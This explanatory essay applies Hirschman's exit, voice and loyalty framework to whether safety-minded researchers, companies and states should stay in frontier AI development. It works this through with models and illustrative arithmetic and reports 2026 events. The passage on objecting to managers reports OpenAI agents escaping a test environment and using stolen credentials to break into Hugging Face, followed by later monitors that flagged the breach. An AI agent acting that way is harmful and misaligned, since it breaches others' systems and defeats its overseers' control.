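# Exit or Voice: When Safety-Minded People, Companies and States Should Stay in AI Development and When They Should Leave

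## What exit and voice mean, and who has to choose

Exit and voice are two ways of responding to an organisation that is going wrong. To exit is to leave the organisation or refuse to deal with it, and to use voice is to try to change it from within, by complaint, argument, vote, petition or disclosure. The economist Albert Hirschman set out the distinction in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which discusses customers, parents and party members. People, companies and governments that help develop artificial intelligence now face the same choice if they think the work is too dangerous as it is being done.

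A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI in late 2026 might believe that the company's next model could cause a catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe colleagues with much the same worry. Many no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and they were debating whether to keep them for internal use, sell only narrower products, or stop training more powerful ones. The researcher can argue for one of these courses, keep working and say nothing, or leave. Jacob Coxon left, saying that AI companies are gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who was still in his job, leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are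 gambling with our lives*, reported Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Capability research makes models more powerful, and safety research makes them controllable and less harmful. The two overlap in practice, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. This is a problem for anyone who justifies staying by saying they only do safety work.

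The companies describe themselves as caught in a race. Each expects its rivals to keep training stronger models whatever it does, so it believes that stopping alone would lose it its customers and its influence over the rules without much delaying the danger. Some add that a careful company in the lead is better than a careless one. If every company reasons this way, they all continue work that many of their own staff would prefer everyone to stop. Employees who object face a similar argument, that somebody else will take the job if they leave.

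### Hirschman's theory

According to the economist Susan Helper, the theory began with Hirschman thinking about the worsening service of Nigeria's state railway. Trucks had taken freight from the railway even on very long hauls where trains should have had the advantage, such as carrying the groundnut harvest from the north to the ports. An economist would expect this competition to force the railway to improve, but it had not. Hirschman gave two reasons. The railway could draw on public funds, so its managers did not much fear losing revenue. Complaints might have moved them more, but the shippers with the most to complain about had switched to trucks and no longer had a reason to complain.

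Hirschman found the same pattern in schools. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about education are the most likely to pay for a private one, and the school loses the people who would have complained at meetings. Suppose the state school has slipped three quality points below the private school, which costs $10,000 a year. The gap is worth $12,000 to a family that would pay $4,000 a point, so that family moves. It is worth only $3,000 to a family that would pay $1,000 a point, so that family stays. A fall in quality can therefore drive out the most demanding customers first, whereas a rise in price drives out the least attached. Falling quality has this effect only where a better, more expensive alternative exists. If the only alternative is cheaper and worse, the demanding families are the last to go. A worried AI researcher's choice therefore depends a good deal on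 whether there is somewhere better to work.

Hirschman objected to economists' habit of considering only exit, not to exit itself. Milton Friedman had proposed school vouchers so that parents could express their views directly, by withdrawing their children. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* quotes Hirschman's retort that a less well-trained person might think "the direct way of expressing views is to express them!" The option to leave makes voice more effective, because managers listen harder to a member who might leave, but an easy way out also gives members less reason to complain. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* later derived both effects mathematically.

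For Hirschman, loyalty is the attachment that makes a member stay and complain when leaving would be easier. He compared it to a protective tariff, which temporarily shelters an industry so that it has time to improve. Loyalty keeps the people who care most from leaving at the first disappointment, and it gives weight to their threat to leave when they finally make it. But loyalty must have limits, because a member who would never leave cannot credibly threaten to.

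Hirschman's follow-up article *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1974) collected some early evidence that exit drains voice. A 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, found that black residents, who had fewer places to move to because of housing segregation, were more likely to respond to neighbourhood problems with political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas. In rural Italy before the First World War, provinces with little emigration had more labour militancy and more socialist votes. However, the survey asked people about their intentions, and the Italian provinces also differed in who owned and worked the land, which could account for both the emigration and the militancy. A later review, *Exit, voice and loyalty* (Dowding, John and colleagues, 2000), called the results up to then "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive the original idea was. The draining of voice is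 therefore safer to treat as a tendency to look for in each case than as a law.

### A danger that leaving does not escape

A customer who dislikes a brand of soap can switch brands and no longer be affected by the old one. A member who resigns from a political party still lives in the country the party governs. Economists call clean air and national defence public goods because everyone within reach gets them whether or not they paid. Hirschman paired public goods with public evils, which reach everyone in the same way, so a person who stops helping to produce a public evil is still affected by it.

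If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, it is about as pure a public evil as there is, because a researcher who resigns is as exposed to it afterwards as before. A customer switching soaps compares the old brand with the new one, but the researcher has to compare the world in which they stay with the world in which they leave. If leaving would make the company even slightly more reckless, the researcher bears the consequences along with everyone else.

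Hirschman drew two opposing conclusions from this. The first is that members may rightly stay in an organisation they think harmful, and have more reason to stay as the harm grows, provided their presence makes some difference. Hirschman saw that this reasoning is dangerous, because it can justify staying however bad the organisation gets and works best as an excuse in the worst organisations. The second is that people who leave will still care what the organisation does, so they can keep opposing it. If working on the inside changes nothing, it makes sense to leave and fight from outside. Choosing between the two requires estimating what the person's presence changes, and Hirschman offered no method for doing that.

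A person may also refuse to take part in something wrong even if the refusal changes nothing, and the argument does not address this reason for exit. In the follow-up article, Hirschman quoted *The Ethical Investor*, a book by John Simon and colleagues about university shareholdings, which warned that selling objectionable shares tends to involve the seller in "illusions about moral purity". Simon and colleagues advised selling only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed. Their warning is fair to anyone who thinks resigning will fix the problem, but it is a weaker reply to a researcher who never claimed that and simply does not want to build the technology.

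The same article gave two further reasons to expect voice where the public is in danger. The first is that people usually find complaining a chore, but in a public cause they can come to find it rewarding for its own sake. Hirschman expected a firm's customers to leave quietly if a product's taste got duller and to speak up if it became a health hazard. The second is that when nobody yet knows how to provide what people want, the producer needs detailed information, and people who leave silently give it almost none. Hirschman had services such as day care and psychiatry in mind, but controlling very powerful AI also fits the description, if Hubinger's reply is a fair account of the current situation. This second reason applies only where managers lack knowledge and want it. If they already understand the objection and have decided to go ahead for commercial reasons, a better-informed complaint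 will not do much.

### Barry's objections

The political philosopher Brian Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, set out to test the internal logic of Hirschman's book and found several faults in it. The simplest is that exit and voice are not alternatives. As Schoppa summarises the point, a member makes two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak, and so has four courses open:

| | Say nothing | Speak |
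|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | Carry on in silence | Complain, vote or petition from inside |
| **Leave** | Quiet exit | Public exit |

Silence inside the organisation is easy to overlook when considering only exit and voice. It matters a great deal here because a researcher who stays "to have influence" but never uses it belongs in the top left of the table, even if they believe otherwise.

Barry also separated speaking alone from joining with others to speak. A researcher can write a critical memo on their own, but a petition needs signatures. Each possible signer would benefit from its success without signing and takes some risk by signing, so each has a reason to leave it to others. Hirschman granted that apparent apathy is often concern combined with the hope that someone else will make the effort. Schoppa describes how such groups form anyway. If nearly everyone joins, success is close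 to certain and each person bears little of the burden; if only a few do, they make the effort and get nothing. The result depends on what each person expects the others to do. A shock that raises the stakes for many people can change those expectations, and so can well-connected individuals who make joining normal. Schoppa argues that both work best on people with few chances of leaving, and concludes that leaders respond when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but less so when some can leave and the rest are too few or too scattered to organise.

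Barry's third complaint was that loyalty is an "ad hoc equation-filler" that could account for almost any outcome, since members who stay can be called loyal and those who leave can be said to have lost their loyalty. The concept is still usable if one looks for people's attachment before seeing what they choose, and separates it from what they would lose by leaving. A researcher who stays only because valuable company shares have not yet vested should not be counted as loyal. Hirschman also conceded in his 1974 article that people can lose a lot by leaving even where no loyalty is involved.

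In *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework*, Dowding and John studied public services and split voice into private complaint, voting and collective action, and exit into three kinds of move. Hirschman's observation that the most concerned people may leave first still stands, as does his argument about public evils, but the idea of a single choice between leaving and speaking does not.

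### Ways of leaving

In a quiet exit, the leaver gives no reason or an innocuous one. This requires the least sacrifice from the leaver but gives the organisation the least information, because managers can attribute the departure to money or tiredness. They may even be relieved. Hirschman similarly interpreted Fidel Castro's willingness to let disaffected Cubans emigrate as a way to have fewer opponents at home without a larger secret police. In a public exit, or public resignation, the leaver openly states the objection. The leaver gives up access and perhaps future jobs, and that sacrifice helps persuade listeners.

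Threatening to exit is a form of voice, since the person making the threat is still inside and would prefer to stay on better terms. The threat works only if others believe it. Most of OpenAI's staff made such a threat together in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and an offer of jobs at Microsoft made it believable. That case is somewhat at odds with Schoppa's argument, because an easy way out helped the staff act together.

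Leaving for a rival is the most ambiguous kind of exit, because it can reward a more careful company with talent or speed up a competitor. Hirschman pointed out that when several suppliers are equally bad, dissatisfied customers may keep switching among them. Each supplier then gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so none of them notices the discontent. Researchers who move between frontier companies over safety could produce the same result if the companies don't really differ, and whether they do is a disputed question of fact.

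### Researchers, companies and states

A researcher can leave a project, an employer or the whole field. Changing projects is the mildest form of exit, and someone may move from capability research to safety research while staying with the same employer. A researcher can usually choose other work but has little power alone.

A company can leave the AI race through a unilateral pause, stopping capability research without waiting for its rivals. It can also withdraw from a national market, turn down a customer or quit a committee that writes technical standards. Leaving frontier development means giving up the work that funds everything else it does, including its safety research, and its managers answer to investors as well as to their own judgement. Leading companies also have a voice that no employee has, because governments ask them what the rules should be.

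A state can walk out of treaty talks, withdraw from an agreement it has signed, or refuse to trade in some technology. The argument about public evils applies fully to states, because the effects of an AI catastrophe would cross borders. States have one form of voice that researchers lack. In negotiations that require consensus, any member can block a decision, and a state that leaves gives up this veto.

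## Estimating what one person's staying or leaving changes

Hirschman offered no way to estimate what a person's presence in an organisation changes, but a rough one is not hard to write down. Take a researcher at a frontier AI company who believes that the company's progress does harm. Leaving can help in two ways. A public resignation may change something outside the company, such as a law, and the company may progress a little more slowly without the researcher. Staying helps if the researcher manages to change decisions from inside. The comparison is then between

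leaving, worth s·E + (1 − ρ)·a·C

and staying, worth v·e·T.

The values in the table are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic. Harm is measured in points, with 100,000 points equal to all the harm the company's progress would do over the next three years, excluding harm that rivals would do anyway.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chance that a public exit changes something outside | 1% |
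| E | Worth of that change | 1,000 points |
| a | The person's share of the company's progress | 1/1,500 |
| ρ | Replaceability: the part of the leaver's work that others would do anyway | 0.9 |
| C | Harm of the company's progress | 100,000 points |
| v | Yearly chance of changing a decision inside | 2% |
| e | Worth of changing it | 200 points |
| T | Years left | 3 |

The researcher is one of 1,500. Others would do nine-tenths of the researcher's work anyway, so leaving reduces the company's progress by a tenth of 1/1,500, or about 0.007%, which is worth 6.7 points. The publicity adds 1% of 1,000 points, or 10, for a total of 16.7 points. Staying is worth 2% × 200 × 3, or 12 points.

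Small changes reverse this result. If the researcher leaves quietly, s is zero and leaving is worth only 6.7 points. If v is 3% instead of 2%, staying is worth 18. Replaceability matters less for someone acting alone, since moving ρ from 0.99 to 0.5 raises the value of the slowdown from 0.7 points to 33. Reasonable guesses about s could run from 0.01% to 10%, which puts the value of the publicity between 0.1 and 100 points. Guesses about v could run from zero, for someone who never objects, to perhaps 20% for someone senior, which would make staying worth 120 points. The choice therefore depends mostly on how much notice outsiders would take and how much influence the researcher has. Researchers can at least check their influence by counting the decisions in the past year that went differently because they objected.

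The severity of the danger has little effect on whether a person should stay or leave. A researcher who comes to think AI is ten times as dangerous should raise E, C and e about tenfold, which multiplies the value of both staying and leaving by about ten and doesn't change which is higher. Two people who agree about the danger can still be right to choose differently. The time left matters more. If only one year is left, staying is worth 4 points instead of 12, while a resignation that changes a law could be worth as much as before, unless the law would come too late.

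### Leaving together, and leaving later

Suppose that 150 of the 1,500 researchers leave at once. A company can fill one vacancy from its pile of applications, but it will struggle to fill 150, especially when the people who would have trained the recruits have also left. If good replacements run short and ρ drops to 0.5, progress falls by half of a tenth, or 5%. That is 750 times the effect of one departure, and each leaver's share of the slowdown rises from 6.7 points to 33. A researcher may therefore have good reason to leave with others but little reason to leave alone, so each waits for the others to leave.

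Enough people are worried that such numbers are conceivable. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported on a July statement whose signatories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. But signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job, and the signatories were spread across four companies.

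Leaving is also harder to reverse than staying, because someone who has resigned in public will rarely get the same access back. This makes staying more valuable when the researcher is unsure how much influence they have. Suppose v is equally likely to be 5% or zero. Staying for all three years is then worth 15 points on average, slightly less than the 16.7 from leaving at once. But if one year is enough to find out which it is, the researcher can stay if v is 5%, which is worth 30 points, and leave if it is zero, which is still worth 14.4 because only the first year's slowdown is lost. The average is then 22.2 points.

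The researcher can learn little from one year without success, because if v is 5%, nineteen years out of twenty would look the same. Better evidence is whether managers answer objections with reasons, and whether anyone in a similar post has ever changed a decision. The researcher should also fix the test and the date beforehand, because otherwise they could extend the trial every year and never leave.

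### When the work is safety research

For a safety researcher the formula needs another term, because leaving can also reduce the company's safety work. Let b be the person's share of that work and S the harm that all of it prevents. Leaving is then worth s·E + (1 − ρ)·(a·C − b·S). Suppose the company has 100 safety researchers who together prevent 20,000 points of harm, so b·S is 200. Their methods also speed up the company's products, and each of them contributes a third as much to this as a capability researcher, so a·C is 22. With ρ at 0.9, leaving is worth 10 − 17.8, or −7.8 points, while staying is worth 12.

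The result depends heavily on S, which is probably the most disputed number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model on the ratings. Researchers presented it as safety work, but it also did a great deal to make chatbots good enough to sell. If most of a company's safety work is like this, S might be 1,000 instead of 20,000, and the speed-up might be as large as any capability researcher's. Leaving would then be the better choice, worth 15.7 points.

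It is easy to get S wrong in either direction. Preventing harm is mostly less visible than speeding up a product, so a scrupulous person may give up a lot of useful safety work to avoid a small contribution to progress. But employers tend to promote people whose work helps the product, which makes it tempting to call that work safety. As a defence, some safety staff have suggested a pledge to refuse capability work, take on a safety project only after judging its net effect, and keep exposing their plans to critics outside the companies. The outside critics are probably the most useful part, since someone who is fooling themselves could keep the rest of the pledge in good conscience.

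### How replaceable people are

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues for taking alignment jobs. The background is a dispute over "prosaic alignment", roughly the attempt to make current kinds of models behave well. Critics say that its techniques will probably fail on systems far more capable than people. They also say that the work speeds companies up, because companies cannot release a model without some alignment, and that it reduces the chance of a minor disaster that might frighten governments into a pause. Defenders say that researchers learn things they will need later, and that the techniques could make it safe to use models a generation or two beyond today's, which could then help with alignment research.

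Halberstadt thinks this debate is worth having but irrelevant to whether someone should accept a job at a frontier company, because plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind and somebody just as good will take the job. Halberstadt expects the replacement not to care about catastrophic risk, and to prefer research that helps release the current model over research that might still work on a much stronger one.

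In the formula, this means giving ρ two values, one close to 1 for the part of the job that speeds the company up and a lower one, say 0.6, for the part that prevents harm. For the safety researcher with a b·S of 200, leaving would then be worth 10 − 80, or −70 points. Halberstadt offers no evidence that replacements care less, but it is plausible, because people who share the leaver's worries are the most likely to turn the job down.

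A commenter called RationalElf drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If someone else would do the job just as well, the worried researcher is free to do something more useful, such as working at METR, which tests AI models, or Encode, which campaigns on AI policy. Both are short of talent, and probably only people who worry about the risk will fill their posts. RationalElf also doubted the premise, suspecting that alignment posts at leading companies sometimes stay empty or go to clearly weaker candidates. RationalElf based this on many acquaintances in these posts who were unreliable or had long unproductive spells. Halberstadt replied that this matters only to someone who would be much better than the next candidate, and that the advice was for people whose alternative is ordinary work outside AI safety. With that restriction, the two hardly disagree about who should apply.

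Neither of them had hiring data. A researcher could get some by asking how long similar posts stayed open and how strong the runner-up was. It also matters where replacements come from and where leavers go. The field is still one person short if the company hires a replacement from another frontier company, but it loses nobody if the leaver joins a rival. So ρ can be 0.9 for the company and quite different for the world, and the value for the world is the one that matters if the worry is a global catastrophe.

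Taken literally, the replaceability argument also proves too much, because if ρ is exactly 1, nobody does harm by taking any job, including one in capability research. Halberstadt concedes in a footnote that there is no clear-cut answer to this, and falls back on saying that capability research is obviously bad while prosaic alignment is a borderline case. Setting ρ slightly below 1 gives a better answer, because the small part of the work that nobody else would have done is harmful in capability research and can be useful in safety research.

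Halberstadt's other argument does not depend on ρ. A person who joins can later resign, ideally with colleagues, and that will impress the employer and the public far more than saying one could have had the job but didn't want it. Joining therefore raises s. Halberstadt advises new recruits to publish beforehand the conditions under which they would resign, so that friends can hold them to it.

### The people who remain

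When cautious people leave, the staff who remain are less cautious on average. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 researchers are cautious, and 150 of these leave. With ρ at 0.5, the company in effect hires 75 replacements. If one in twenty replacements is cautious, the company has about 154 cautious researchers out of 1,425, and their share falls from 20% to 11%. Suppose also that the yearly chance of staff objections stopping a dangerous decision is half the cautious share, and that stopping one is worth 10,000 points. The chance falls from 10% to 5.4%, an expected loss of about 1,400 points over three years. This loss replaces v·e·T for the group and should not be added to it. The slowdown is worth 5,000 points, so leaving together is still better.

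If replacements are plentiful and ρ stays at 0.9, progress falls by only 1%, a gain of 1,000 points, while the loss of cautious staff still does about 1,400 points of harm. The mass resignation then does more harm than good unless the publicity makes up the difference. Replaceability can therefore determine whether a group should resign, though it matters little to one researcher acting alone.

Colleagues also influence each other's opinions, which can make the loss larger. If another 50 cautious researchers stop speaking up after their allies leave, the loss at a ρ of 0.5 rises from 1,400 points to about 1,900. People who favour staying argue that if worried people left in large numbers, the field would slow very slightly and companies would become much less willing to admit problems or support regulation. Their opponents reply that someone who leaves can put the same effort into campaigning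 from outside, and that staying should be compared with what that campaigning would achieve. The answer depends partly on how open the company still is to persuasion.

Departures can also embolden those who stay, by showing them how many colleagues shared their doubts. Gehlbach gives the example of East Germany in 1989, where citizens learned how discontented their neighbours were only when large numbers of them left. Comparing counties and towns, Pfaff and Kim found that protest rose with emigration up to a point, beyond which more emigration went with less protest. A company may have a similar turning point, but nobody knows where it would be.

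### Why voting can beat selling

Economists have studied a similar choice among shareholders. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models an economy where each firm does harm h to people around the world unless it pays a cost d to become clean. Becoming clean is good for society when h is greater than d. Some investors are socially responsible, meaning that they give other people's welfare a weight λ between 0 and 1. An investor with a λ of 0.01 would give up a dollar to bring others more than a hundred.

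Suppose first that shareholders vote on whether a firm should become clean. An investor with a tiny stake bears a tiny part of the cost, but a decisive vote secures the whole benefit, so even a tiny λ is enough to make the investor vote for it. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have incinerated a toxic substance for $19 million and avoided about $350 million of harm, but it kept polluting the Ohio River. Incineration would have cost the Bronfman family, which owned about a fifth of the company, $3.8 million, and the family would have preferred pollution only if its λ was below about 0.01. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole market would have lost 19 cents. Broccardo and colleagues stress that they have no evidence the Bronfmans took part in the decision. If a majority of shareholders care about others at all, the vote gives the result that is best for society, and it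 binds those who voted against.

Suppose responsible investors sell their shares in dirty firms instead. The share price falls, which gives managers who want a high price some reason to clean up. But selfish investors buy the cheaper shares, so if a fraction μ of investors sell, the price falls by only μ·d. Each seller gives up the higher return on dirty shares for a small effect on the number of clean firms, so only strongly responsible investors will sell. If all firms faced DuPont's figures, nobody would sell unless some investor had a λ of about 0.04 or more. When most investors are purely selfish, selling does at least as well as voting but still falls short of the best result. It can also do damage by pushing firms into a clean-up that costs more than the harm it prevents.

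As with the 150 researchers, the more investors sell, the more worthwhile it becomes for others to sell, and persuading one large investor can sometimes lead the rest to follow. Broccardo and colleagues add that a boycott by workers would function much like one by consumers, with selfish workers taking the jobs at dirty firms for higher pay. Its success depends on how easily the firms can replace the workers who refuse. They expect it to work better when the staff are highly qualified and hard to find. If a firm dominates the market for its workers and enough of them refuse to work there, they can make it become clean without being worse off themselves. Frontier AI is probably closer to this case than to an ordinary labour market, since a few companies hire from a small pool of experts.

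The result in favour of voice applies less well to AI staff, because it depends on a binding vote, which they do not have. They can petition, but managers can ignore the petition. Researchers who hold a lot of company stock also resemble the Bronfmans more than the small investor who loses 19 cents. In the model everyone knows h, but AI researchers disagree enormously about the harm. Even for shareholders, founders can write rules into the company's charter that make it hard for outside investors to win a vote.

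In the model, exit's weakness is that people may not stick to it. Once a firm has cleaned up, investors who sold are tempted to buy the more profitable shares of dirty firms, and a researcher who has resigned may similarly accept a generous offer to come back. But the model also takes people's values as fixed, so it leaves out what may be exit's main advantage, that publicity can change those values. The press covers a shareholder vote at most twice, but it can cover an exit campaign every time someone well known joins. Broccardo and colleagues accept that a committed minority may therefore do better by leaving, though they see no guarantee that the campaigns that succeed will be the ones that deserve to. In the researcher's calculation, this effect belongs in s·E, the least certain term.

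### Bargaining with people who can leave

Gehlbach's model replaces the vote with bargaining. An organisation's leaders choose a policy worth x to the members and 1 − x to themselves, where x lies between 0 and 1. If the members leave, they get a payoff of q and the leaders get r. The sum of q and r is less than 1, so both sides can gain from avoiding a break. Unorganised members can only accept the leaders' offer or leave, so the leaders offer exactly q. Organising reduces the members' payoff by w but lets them bargain for half of the gain, which gives them (1 + q − r)/2 before w is subtracted. Organising is therefore worthwhile if w is less than (1 − q − r)/2.

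Suppose that q and r are both 0.2. Disorganised members get 0.2 and organised members get 0.5, so organising is worth 0.3 to them. If better jobs elsewhere raise q to 0.6, disorganised members get 0.6 and organised members get 0.7. Members are better off either way, but organising is now worth only 0.1 to them. Hirschman expected an easy way out to have both of these opposing effects.

If instead r rises to 0.6 because the leaders can manage without the members, organised members get only 0.3 and again have little reason to organise. Gehlbach gives the example of Russian workers in the 1990s, who often put up with months of unpaid wages. The arrears were concentrated among employers that dominated their local labour market and had little to fear from workers leaving. Replaceability weakens voice as well as exit. The researcher's calculation uses ρ only to estimate the effect of leaving, but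 a high ρ is probably a reason to set v lower too.

The model also separates two kinds of loyalty. Reluctance to leave lowers q, so leaders can offer members less, and members are worse off even if they organise. A sense of duty to improve the organisation lowers w, which never hurts members and can help them. Leaders always gain by making it harder to organise, but they may be willing to let people leave, since members who can leave easily are less likely to organise.

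Gehlbach's model fits AI staff worst in assuming that members who leave an organisation escape its policy, because a researcher who leaves is still exposed to the danger. For someone who cares mainly about catastrophe, q is therefore low however good the job offers are, which ought to make organising attractive. Gehlbach also assumes that members are identical and know each other's preferences, so nobody in the model ever leaves. He lists both assumptions among its limits. Schoppa objects more broadly to theories in which power comes only from being able to leave easily, because people who cannot leave may act together for that very reason. Gehlbach's model allows for that response, but members gain nothing by it, since the burden of organising is as large as the benefit.

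### Officials who quit in protest

*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) models civil servants under a president whose policy they dislike. "Zealots" care about policy, and "slackers" care only about their jobs. A zealot who objects can carry out the policy or resign. If the zealot resigns, a slacker takes over and the government carries out the policy anyway, so ρ is 1 by assumption. The zealot gains only "clean hands", the relief of not taking part, which the researcher's calculation leaves out. Anyone who values this for its own sake should add it to the benefits of leaving.

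An official in the model quits when the distress of carrying out the policy outweighs the value of still being there after the next election. That value is never negative, because an official who stays can always quit later. The president's most extreme opponents often stay to "wait them out", because they would achieve the most under a friendly successor. Some moderates stay under an extreme president of their own side, thinking "I can make a difference". Most other moderates leave under a hostile president who succeeds in imposing a policy. As the parties alternate in power, agencies end up with extremists and slackers. The loss of initiative mainly hurts a later president of the other party, so a president who drives officials out has little reason to stop.

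A company's managers may be similarly slow to notice what they lose when safety staff leave, if the loss only shows up years later in a failure that nobody warned about. Waiting for those managers to be replaced makes much less sense in a company, though, because chief executives don't face scheduled elections. An AI researcher who stays in hope of better leadership needs some reason to expect it, such as a law in preparation or a board that is losing patience.

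The model also omits any influence on policy that people have after leaving. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a 2026 conference paper based on LinkedIn data, found that American officials with strong policy motives who left during changes of president went disproportionately to non-profits, where they continued to influence policy. If an AI researcher has a similar job to go to, the value of that work counts toward leaving, and it may well be larger than the 16.7 points in the first example.

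## Speaking up inside an AI company, and how it fails

The value of staying depends mostly on v, the yearly chance that a person changes a decision from inside. Staff can argue with their managers, use a formal channel such as a memo to the board, sign a letter with colleagues, speak in public while still employed, or report the company to a regulator. These options are listed roughly in order of increasing risk to the person's job and standing.

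### Objecting to managers

An objection that works usually leaves no public trace, so the public record probably makes private argument look less effective than it is. The best-documented recent case is a failure. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

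In October OpenAI replayed the incident through new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The engineers presumably built those monitors with the breach in mind, so the replay probably overstates how well they work, but it suggests that the two employees had given good advice. The executives had the information but prioritized the schedule.

A formal complaint creates a record, but it also draws attention to the person who makes it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, sent board members a memo in 2023 calling the company's security inadequate. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had shared a safety-planning document with three outside researchers; the company said his complaint to the board had nothing to do with the dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after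 she objected to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff infer that complaining is risky.

Managers can also weaken an objection without dismissing anyone. Platformer's June 2024 column *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle at Meta, Google and OpenAI. A company sets up a safety or ethics team and supports it for a while, then commercial pressure grows and the budget shrinks. Some of the staff protest in public, and the company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a new "Superalignment" team. It dissolved the team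 in May 2024 after both leaders left, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web lists further teams and senior safety staff who left or lost their place in reorganisations over the following two years. When OpenAI later merged safety work into research, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions. It may do so, but it also leaves nobody whose main job is to object.

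### The "Right to Warn" letter

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, though he could have lost nearly $2 million. After journalists reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from their promises. The law had given Kokotajlo little protection, and the company changed its policy because of the publicity.

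In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to end agreements that forbid criticism over risks, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, support a culture that allows open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

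Six of the letter's thirteen signatories were anonymous, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. Only one of the seven named signatories still worked for a frontier company, Google DeepMind. Current employees evidently thought signing by name could end their careers, even though the letter revealed no secrets. The letter probably had its main effect on legislators, who have since taken up its complaint that the law ignores dangers that are not yet illegal.

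### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, far more people signed under their own names. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies when it was published in July, and later more than 1,300. Three former employees counted 394 signatories who worked at OpenAI. The best-known signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and three of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Mark Chen signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. So did Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the start-up Thinking Machines.

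The short statement says that AI could make the future dramatically better, though this isn't guaranteed. It says the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody knows how much that would speed up progress, but capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. Industry, governments and the public may therefore need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. Competition makes each company and country reluctant to slow down alone, and the means to slow everyone down together don't exist. The signatories' only request is that the US government support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

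The signatories did not ask for a pause or for anything from their employers. This explains how a chief executive and his staff could sign the same text, and it made signing fairly safe. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a comment published alongside it, writing that the world was in a "deadly race" that no single participant was willing to leave. Schulman wanted the companies to begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. He said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone who is worried knows how many others are, and knows that the others know it too. Common knowledge eases Barry's problem with collective voice, because a petition that large changes what people expect their colleagues to do.

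The companies did slow down two months later, at least briefly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the sequence of events. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic early that month, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and he promised outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic. Sam Altman agreed the same day and made the same promise. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay without making similar commitments. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. But by 17 November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models that day.

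The request to the government had less success. On 29 September Donald Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies committed to internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary and domestic, while the request's signatories had asked for an international effort. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Four subscribers to AI services also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that a coordinated slowdown breaks antitrust law, and a company can cite that suit when its staff next ask it to coordinate.

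It is hard to say how much of this the statement caused. By September the companies had also disclosed several break-ins by their own agents, and Coxon's resignation had drawn more public attention than the statement had. The statement may have mattered inside the companies, because it showed executives such as Amodei and Pachocki that more than a thousand employees would back a slowdown.

### Speaking alone, and speaking anonymously

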